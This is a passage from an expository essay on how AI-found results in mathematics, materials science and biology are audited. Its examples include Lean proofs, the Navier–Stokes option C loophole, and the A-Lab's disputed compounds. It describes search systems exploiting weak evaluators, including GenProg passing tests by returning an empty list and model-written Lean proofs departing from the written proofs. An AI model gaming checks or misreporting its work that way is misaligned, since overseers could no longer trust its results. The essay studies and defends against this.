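Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no readable paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Although that was too long for referees to read, computers could check the Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct under all four of Buzzard's criteria.

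The Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. Experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Community members put only this statement in a file that imported nothing but Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

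Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded his checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Nanoda checked the exported proof, which was about 62 GB, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64.

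Some runs did not end in a simple pass. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one of its type definitions, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. An auditor should report such outcomes separately, as he did, because a checker that cannot process a proof has not found an error in it.

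Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text bug that Ilunga had exploited. That doesn't weaken the result much, because the communities ran their checks on the export, which is inert data, and nanoda doesn't use Lean's text functions. If a bug had corrupted the export, the corrupted file would still have needed to contain a valid proof for nanoda to accept it.

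Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo using Alpöge's published archive. He also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. By November 21, the code had compiled, the list of axioms contained nothing unexpected, Lean's proof kernel had accepted every file, and nanoda had checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without an error. These checks also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

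Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a Claude product helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been a problem, but the verdicts came from proof kernels, and both mathematicians published what others need to rerun the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It is a rewrite of the same argument, so it is not an independent proof of the hypothesis, but it is far easier to check. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator with six proof kernels, including two variants of Lean's own, and all six accepted it after five hours. His computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

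Such shortening may become necessary for audits. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of running external proof kernels does not scale to that size. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that can process a proof in stages.

Six proof kernels accepted the proof, but that does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, and his second draft is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof does not depend on the guide, so these gaps do not affect it.

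## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even a proof that every proof kernel accepts may not prove the intended statement. The formal statement is therefore part of the evaluator, and a search can exploit a gap in it. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone formalizes it without requiring the numbers to be positive, an AI system can give 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a counterexample, and Lean will accept this as a disproof.

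Statement fidelity means that the formal statement means the same as the informal claim, and it often depends on details as small as that one word. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 raised a less common problem. Mathematicians agreed on what the official question meant, but many had wanted a different question answered.

### The equations and option C

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. At every point, the fluid accelerates because of pressure differences, viscosity (friction between neighboring layers, which evens out their speeds) and, optionally, an external force such as gravity. A further equation makes the fluid incompressible. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean the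 equations had stopped describing the fluid.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution under the official problem description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*.

| Option | Space | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
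| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeats periodically | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force that the solver chooses | Some starting flow and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |
| D | Repeats periodically | Any smooth force that the solver chooses | The same |

In infinite space, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances, and the flow's total energy must stay bounded. Fefferman offered the four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

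Option C is not the negation of option A. To disprove A, a solver needs a flow that breaks down with no force. Such a flow would also prove C, because the solver may choose a force of zero. But a proof of C that uses a nonzero force leaves A undecided.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on September 8. About 10,000 agents running on an internal model found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the Lean version.

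### How the blowup works

The problem would be easy if the solver could choose any force. The solver could take a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever balances them. Normally this force becomes infinite too, and Fefferman's conditions rule that out. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* defines the force this way, so the hard part is finding a flow in which the infinite terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

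The flow starts from rest and develops a spinning column that shrinks to a point. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The column's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed:

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

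The exponent on the right is positive, so the energy in the column goes to zero while the speed goes to infinity. If h is 0.005, for example, cutting the remaining time by a factor of a million makes the column about 1,000 times narrower and the flow about 1,070 times faster, but leaves about 0.1% of the energy.

The column has to join a slower flow outside it, and in the ring between them the required force still becomes infinite. The proof therefore adds pulses to the ring. Their velocities average to zero around the axis, but they still carry momentum. If fluid moving outward spins slightly faster than average and fluid moving inward spins slightly slower, both movements carry spin outward. OpenAI's system arranged the pulses so that this transport replaces the infinite part of the force, then added further corrections until the remaining force was smooth.

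One flow that blows up does not prove option C by itself, because the same force and starting conditions might also allow another flow that stays smooth. The proof ends with a uniqueness argument that rules out a second flow.

### Settled as written

Nine days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) posted *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, which proves that OpenAI's construction cannot work without its force. The proof covers any flow that shares two features with OpenAI's: its average around the axis obeys the same kind of limits on speed and steepness, and a small core around the singular point is perfectly symmetric about the axis. Such a flow does not blow up at that point if the force is zero or, more generally, real-analytic.

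An analytic function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere. A smooth function need not be analytic. For example, it can be exactly zero in one region and rise gradually from zero in the next, as OpenAI's force does. If the force is analytic, an older theorem shows that the velocity is also analytic in space at each moment before the blowup. Because the velocity is symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric everywhere, which rules out the pulses. Constantin and colleagues then show that a symmetric flow within the same limits stays regular. Constant gravity is analytic, so it could not drive this blowup either.

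Howlett reported in Scientific American that September, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that most experts think of the problem without a force and that OpenAI's model had, in a sense, exploited a loophole. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem" was not. Diego Córdoba did not consider a force out of place, since every known fluid is subject to one. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of building a force to cause a blowup. Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved," according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

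Option C can fairly be called a loophole, but the word is misleading for what the agents did, because those that proved C answered the question they were given. Option C had been in the official statement for 26 years, and OpenAI gave options A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Fefferman had expected option C to keep the heart of the problem, but the result of Constantin and colleagues is good evidence that it didn't, at least for this kind of construction.

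The version without a force did not stay open for long. On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had found an unforced blowup with heavy use of AI. Their flow cannot have both of the features that Constantin and colleagues studied, so it must differ from OpenAI's in an essential way. Howlett had written that OpenAI's result would never answer the question that mathematicians really care about. Howlett was right about the method, but the question was answered two months later.

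### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

OpenAI published a written proof of more than 160 pages and a Lean version, but Lean checked only the latter. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two differ.

The usual way of producing a Lean proof allows it to differ from the written proof. An AI system starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to repair or avoid it in the code to succeed, but the error stays in the paper.

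Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with two small examples, using GPT-6 Astra. In the first, they gave the model a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

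The written proof in the second example correctly showed that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers. It changed coordinates to make A diagonal, so that the trace became a sum of squares. The Lean proof skipped this step and instead wrote the trace of A² as the sum of all products aᵢⱼ × aⱼᵢ, each of which is a square because aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ.

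In a real proof from OpenAI's paper, Lemma 8.6 differs from the closest Lean theorem. Given a function F with average zero on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), the lemma finds a function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The paper limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

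The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k. Up to constant factors:

- if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has a size of at most k^(−m − 4);
- solving the equation can multiply this by k;
- taking m derivatives multiplies it by another k^m.

The result is k^(−3). In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total is a sum of terms like k × k^(−3) = k^(−2), and that sum is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that gives k^(−4) instead, which requires one more derivative.

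The Lean theorem doesn't establish the paper's stronger bound, though the paper's argument for it is short enough to check by hand and seems sound. The difference doesn't affect the final result, because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as the proof needs.

A second mismatch is in the uniqueness argument, which compares two possible flows and bounds how much the difference in their pressures can contribute at distances beyond R. The paper's bound depends on R and the size of the velocity difference, while the Lean version also depends on how steeply the velocity difference varies.

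This time the reasoning differs as well. The paper cites a theorem about the Riesz transform, an operator that relates the pressure to the velocity. The Lean proof uses only the simplest case of that theorem, which is easy to prove, and compensates with a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivative and so brings in the steepness. Neither bound follows directly from the other, though the Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment before the blowup, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

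GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in little more than three minutes. But the team had named the passage in its prompts and said it suspected a mistranslation, so this is weak evidence that a model would find such problems without help. Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They argue only that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, not that it is wrong. In the text they quote from its code repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of the paper's "results", which need not mean its individual steps. Still, a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 should not cite the Lean code as proof of the bound in the paper.

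Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since worked through the argument and written a readable account in two parts, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026). In November they added a simpler, self-contained version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). Their work supports the ideas of the written proof in a way that the Lean check could not, though it does not certify every lemma in OpenAI's text.

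### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translating mathematics in general. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if such an n exists. For equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always decide whether it does, even if the program could solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The decision gets harder without limit as definitions add more layers of "for every" and "there exists".

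Lean gives no warning in such a case. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has a solution, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the n in the textbook does not exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and proves an identity about an n that does not exist under the textbook's definition.

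The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, which people could not do either. It doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. It also assumes that the translator has to decide whether n exists. A translator could instead write "if such an n exists, then…", which makes the assumption explicit and leaves the question open.

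A failed project better illustrates the practical difficulty. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Lean users quickly disputed the claim, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the project had proved the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib and had failed on the rest. To check whether its translations were faithful, Meta had mostly asked other AI systems.

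### Literal readings of Erdős problems

Wording matters even more when a search covers hundreds of problems at once. Paul Erdős posed many problems, often in a sentence or two, and a website lists them and tracks which are still open. In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems the site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study counted 13 as addressed. Aletheia found seemingly new solutions to five of these on its own and located existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of autonomous solutions at four.

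*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that others had already published. The 700 is also an unreliable total, since "open" on the website meant only that its editors knew of no solution.

A loosely worded problem can also have an easy answer that nobody intended. If one problem in a hundred were like this, a search through 700 would include about seven, more than the five new solutions in the study. These problems would be among the easiest to "solve", so their proofs would make up a large share of those accepted unless someone compared each proof with what Erdős had meant.

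*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own and for which nobody could find an earlier solution. While the AI systems were working on it, the problem's vague wording online left Erdős's intended meaning unclear. Lean could not resolve this, because it needs a precise statement and somebody has to choose one. A proof can be valid for the chosen statement and still leave open whether it answers Erdős's question.

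One safeguard is to choose the problems and check their wording before the search begins. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, set a budget of $300 per problem, and required a formal proof of every solution.

### How to check a statement

A good check begins with two or more people who know the field each writing the formal statement from the original source, without looking at the version that came with the proof. If their versions differ, they can try to prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. An equivalence proof that uses the theorem itself doesn't show that the versions mean the same thing, because a proved theorem is logically equivalent to every other proved statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. It is safer to compare the definitions one by one, for example by proving that both versions of "smooth solution with bounded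 energy" describe exactly the same flows.

The next step is to test the definitions on cases with known answers. For option D, one such case is a fluid that moves in flat layers, with velocity

e^(−4π²νt) × sin(2πy)

in the x direction and zero in the other two, where ν is the viscosity and t is time. This flow solves the equations exactly, with no external force and constant pressure. A correct formal definition of a solution must accept it, and must reject it if someone changes 4π² to 5π². Default values need tests too. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can have a value in Lean where ordinary mathematics gives it none.

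Then the auditors should look for trivial proofs of the statement and of its negation. Suppose a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem requires only a flow that blows up and a force that is smooth before the blowup, but not necessarily at that moment. The auditors can then prove it in a few lines by defining the force as whatever balances the equations.

Another trivial proof uses no force. The entire fluid moves in the x direction at speed t/(1 − t), driven by the pressure −x/(1 − t)². This flow satisfies the equations, starts from rest and reaches infinite speed at t = 1. In infinite space, the energy condition excludes it, because an infinite amount of moving fluid has infinite energy. In periodic space, each repeating block has finite energy, so the flow is excluded only if the pressure must also repeat. Fefferman's official statement originally left that requirement implicit, and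 an erratum has since made it explicit. The omission would not have made option D trivial, because D requires a case with no smooth solution, and a fluid at rest is a smooth solution here. With the same omission, a formal version that required only a flow that blows up would have been trivial to prove.

Attempts of this kind do catch bad statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, dropped a version of Vaught's conjecture during a review because that version follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis. The conjecture says, roughly, that a theory in logic has either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between these two. The project mainly used AI agents to write and review its Lean statements, so this is a small piece of evidence that such agents can find trivial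 proofs, even though Meta's AI checks missed serious errors.

Before a search starts, the people setting it up should ask specialists which versions of the problem they would accept a solution to. Comparing a Lean theorem with Fefferman's text can confirm that the theorem matches option C, but it would not reveal that most groups were working on the version without a force.

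## Laboratory and data findings, where no exact checker exists

Specialists can compare a Lean statement with the official problem, and a proof kernel can check every step of the proof. No similar procedure can establish that a powder contains a new compound or that a group of virus genes works together. The evaluator for these claims is an instrument and the software that interprets its readings, or sometimes a simulation. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

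Interpreting instrument readings usually involves fitting a model. Software calculates what the instrument would record if a certain explanation were true, adjusts the unknown quantities to match the readings, and measures the remaining mismatch. A close fit shows that the explanation could be right, but another explanation, including one nobody tried, may fit just as well. Publishing the readings doesn't certify a claim about the sample, because they show only what the instrument recorded.

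### How the A-Lab decided that it had made a compound

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe 17 days in which it tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. For each target, the lab worked as follows:

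1. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders and a furnace temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An X-ray instrument scanned the product for eight minutes.
4. A neural network compared the scan with simulated ones, named the compounds in the powder and estimated the share of each.
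5. A second program tested this answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated X-ray pattern is as close as possible to the measured one.
6. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the lab counted it as made. Otherwise another algorithm could propose new recipes.

Steps 4 and 5 were the evaluator. The neural network was trained on 200 simulated scans of each compound on a list of the target and known compounds that share its elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of versions that gave that answer. This is a weak safeguard because all the versions were trained on the same list, so they could agree on a wrong answer if the powder contained something not on the list. The refinement program minimized the mismatch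 between the two patterns, but a flexible model can sometimes achieve a small mismatch with the wrong compound.

Retrying made these errors more likely to produce a false success. The lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30% produced their target. Suppose the software wrongly reported the target in 2% of the samples that didn't contain it. A target that could never form would then have an 11% chance of being reported at least once in six attempts. With 20 such targets, the lab would report about two compounds that it hadn't made.

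### Ordered and disordered crystals

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. X-rays reflect strongly from it at angles that depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, and each strong reflection appears as a line in the scan. The databases that supplied the A-Lab's targets describe ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a real powder, two elements often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. A disordered version of a predicted compound may have been known for decades.

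The two versions can have very similar scans. Imagine a crystal whose layers alternate between element A, which scatters X-rays with strength a, and element B, with strength b. At some angles, the waves from neighboring layers arrive exactly out of step and partly cancel, leaving a line with an intensity proportional to (a − b)². If the elements are mixed at random, all layers are the same on average, the waves cancel completely and the line disappears. At other angles the waves add up, and both versions have a line proportional to (a + b)². The extra line of the ordered version therefore has a relative intensity of

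((a − b) / (a + b))².

Scattering strength is roughly proportional to an atom's number of electrons. Molybdenum has 42 and iridium has 77, so the extra line is about 9% as strong as a main line and should be visible in a good scan. Iron has 26 and cobalt has 27, so the extra line is only about 0.04% as strong, far too weak for an ordinary scan to detect.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt by physicists at the University of Florida to make 34 predicted compounds by melting metals together. The team fitted ordered and disordered models to their scans. For a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, the predicted structure would have produced an extra line at 23.6 degrees. The line was absent from the data, so the molybdenum and iridium had not separated as predicted. For two compounds of aluminum,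 iron and cobalt, the team couldn't determine whether the iron and cobalt were ordered. Neutrons could help because iron and cobalt nuclei scatter them very differently.

### The re-analysis and the correction

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined 43 products from the A-Lab work, 41 reported by the lab and two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. They concluded that none was a new material. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the re-analysis, about two thirds were more likely known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest had also been reported before. Leeman's group blamed unreliable automated refinement and predictions that ignored disorder.

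The Berkeley team responded in an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), acknowledging that the claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation" and explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team also refined all the scans again by hand, and reviewers assessed this work.

| Count | What it means |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | The original claim |
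| 40 of 57 | The count without a compound that the team had included in the training data by mistake |
| 36 of 57 | The count without four more compounds, which X-rays alone can't distinguish from other known ones |
| 0 of 43 | Products that Leeman and colleagues accept as new to science |

The last two rows are consistent. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if it is partly disordered, because the databases can't represent disorder. That rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can find a working recipe, but it doesn't show that the product is new. According to the corrected paper, earlier reports describe the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

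The explanation of "new" is less convincing. The paper was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and most readers would have taken "novel" to mean new to science. The title now reads "inorganic materials", but a one-line summary in an online copy of the corrected paper still describes 41 "novel compounds".

A better evaluator for the original claim would have fitted three kinds of model to every scan: the ordered target, its disordered versions, and mixtures of known compounds. It would have accepted the target only if the alternatives fitted clearly worse. The Berkeley team fitted disordered models only by hand, and only when the automatic fit was poor and they suspected disorder. An ordered model that fitted well enough could therefore have passed without being compared with its disordered version.

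A better evaluator would also have tested novelty separately. The A-Lab's targets all came from entries marked "theoretical" in the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals. The team then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from about 24,000 publications. Di Gianluca and colleagues found the database label unreliable, since one of the "theoretical" compounds they had made was already in the main catalog of known crystal structures. Only a later, more thorough literature search turned up the papers on this compound and two others they had made.

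By the Florida group's strict standard, three of its 34 targets succeeded, meaning that the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Ten others formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure. This result isn't directly comparable to the A-Lab's 36 of 57, because the Florida group worked with different chemistry and used a stricter rule. Another group it cites did much better, making 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family that chemists already understood well.

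The A-Lab has since changed its software. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes a later campaign that used *Dara* (2025), a program that ranks several possible sets of compounds by how well each fits the scan. Of 1,035 samples, the robots failed to recover 26 and the researchers excluded nine because the fit was poor. Ranking alternatives is an improvement, but it can't separate compounds whose scans are nearly identical. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends checking such cases with independent measurements of a different kind, and counting attempted, reported and confirmed results separately.

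### GNoME and the limits of calculated stability

The A-Lab checked its targets against calculations from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts crystals. DeepMind announced GNoME at the same time, in November 2023. It reported 2.2 million predicted structures and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. The evaluator was a quantum-mechanical calculation of each crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

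This calculation can be wrong about the competitors as well as the candidate. The A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, a predicted compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, and got LaMnO₃ every time. LaMnO₃ is a long-known compound, but it was highly unstable according to the calculation. With a more realistic energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer count as stable. A search for stable crystals can therefore find one that looks stable because the evaluator underestimates the stability of its main competitor.

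DeepMind pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. That is about 0.2% of the 380,000, but it isn't a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of them. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained rare radioactive elements. They considered the general approach sound and disagreed with DeepMind mainly over whether a predicted structure should count as a discovered material.

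### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic faced a similar objection in September 2026, when it announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude "autonomously discovered" the system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighboring gene and a long row of repeated DNA. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, also has a row of repeats. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a 21-hour search by 950 agents and stresses that the agents found an uncataloged pattern around a known enzyme, not a new sequence.

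*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's preprint, that the agents went through about 200,000 groups of related enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for human review. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, so language models did most of the evaluating. During a side investigation, an agent noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme.

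The announcement combines several claims, and the evidence for them varied widely at the time.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | Anyone with the DNA sequence can check |
| The repeats produce distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests and published data from an infected bacterium |
| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system could become a tool like CRISPR | Resemblance to other systems |
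| Nobody had noticed the pattern before | The agent's literature search, which a Copenhagen biologist disputes |

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic had said in its announcement that the function was unknown, so Harrington was objecting more to the word "discovered" and the comparison with CRISPR than to any stated fact. According to China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery and thought the repeats deserved further study.

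The dispute over priority is harder to settle. Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features". Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found the pattern, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he had worked on the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also discussed its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, according to MIT Technology Review.

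If the Copenhagen group's finding was unpublished, no literature search could have found it, and dated notes or files would be the best evidence of who was first. Whether Claude had help is a separate question. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the DNA. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how the agent found the pattern during the search. Earlier training may still have made the model more likely to look there, and only records of the training data could settle that.

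### When the data themselves are in doubt

These disputes all concern the interpretation of real samples or sequences. A 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, had a different problem. It described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, introducing it to teams at randomly chosen times. The scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper attracted wide attention and praise from leading economists.

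In May 2025 MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked that the paper be withdrawn from a preprint server and from consideration by a journal. It gave no details of what was wrong, citing privacy rules.

This case involved no search and no evaluator to exploit. Rerunning the paper's statistics on the same data would probably have given the same percentages, and a better statistical model would still have relied on that data. A new study at another company couldn't have shown whether the original data were genuine, because it might have found a different effect for ordinary reasons. Asking the company to confirm that it had run the experiment and supplied the files would have been more useful. Records that trace each figure back to its source would make such a check much easier.

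### How to audit a laboratory finding

An audit should start from the raw data, because a published graph may already reflect choices about background noise and which readings to leave out. For a powder like the A-Lab's, the auditor can mix the original scans with scans of known compounds and failed syntheses, remove the labels, and ask specialists to identify the contents. Specialists who don't know which compound the lab hoped to make can't favor it. The auditor can test the software the same way. If the software reports the target in none of 100 samples known to lack it, its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. The rate could still be 2%, as in the earlier example, so a lab that retries its recipes needs a larger test.

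The specialists should also list rival explanations, including disordered versions and impurities, before they fit anything. A model with more adjustable quantities will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so a slightly smaller mismatch means little. A measurement for which the rivals predict different results is more useful. For example, an ordered crystal may produce an extra line in the X-ray scan that a disordered version would not. When X-rays can't distinguish the rivals, an electron microscope may be able to measure which elements are present in single grains of the powder.

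Negative controls are cases where the claimed effect should be absent. A materials lab can run the same recipe without one of the target's elements. The software should then not report the target. For the enzyme system, researchers could disable the reverse transcriptase with a mutation and see whether anything changes during infection. They could also give the agents the DNA surrounding 200,000 randomly chosen genes and count how many equally striking reports they produce. If the agents produced about as many as before, an unusual pattern beside a reverse transcriptase would be weak evidence that the two work together.

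Re-analyzing the original data can't reveal a contaminated furnace or a mislabeled vial, so a second laboratory has to make a new sample from the written recipe, using its own starting powders and instruments. It also has to decide in advance what result would count as success. One failure doesn't refute the claim, since the recipe may omit an important detail, and how many attempts are enough is a question for replication statistics. A success confirms that the recipe gives the same result, but if both laboratories use the same kind of X-ray scan, they can both mistake a known disordered compound for a new ordered one.

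## Independent reimplementation

Independent reimplementation means rebuilding a method, or the program that checks its results, from the written description without using the original code. This tests whether the description is enough to get the result. It takes much more work than rerunning the code, but a rerun misses most evaluator exploits.

### Four ways to repeat a result

GenProg repaired a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only the order of the output. An outsider who reran the original code would get the same perfect score, even with new lists to sort. But someone who wrote a new checker from the problem statement, "return the same items in order", would probably compare the items too, and the repair would fail at once. If someone instead rebuilt GenProg from the paper, and the paper described the original test accurately,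 the new system might well produce the same empty-list program.

| What the outsider does | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
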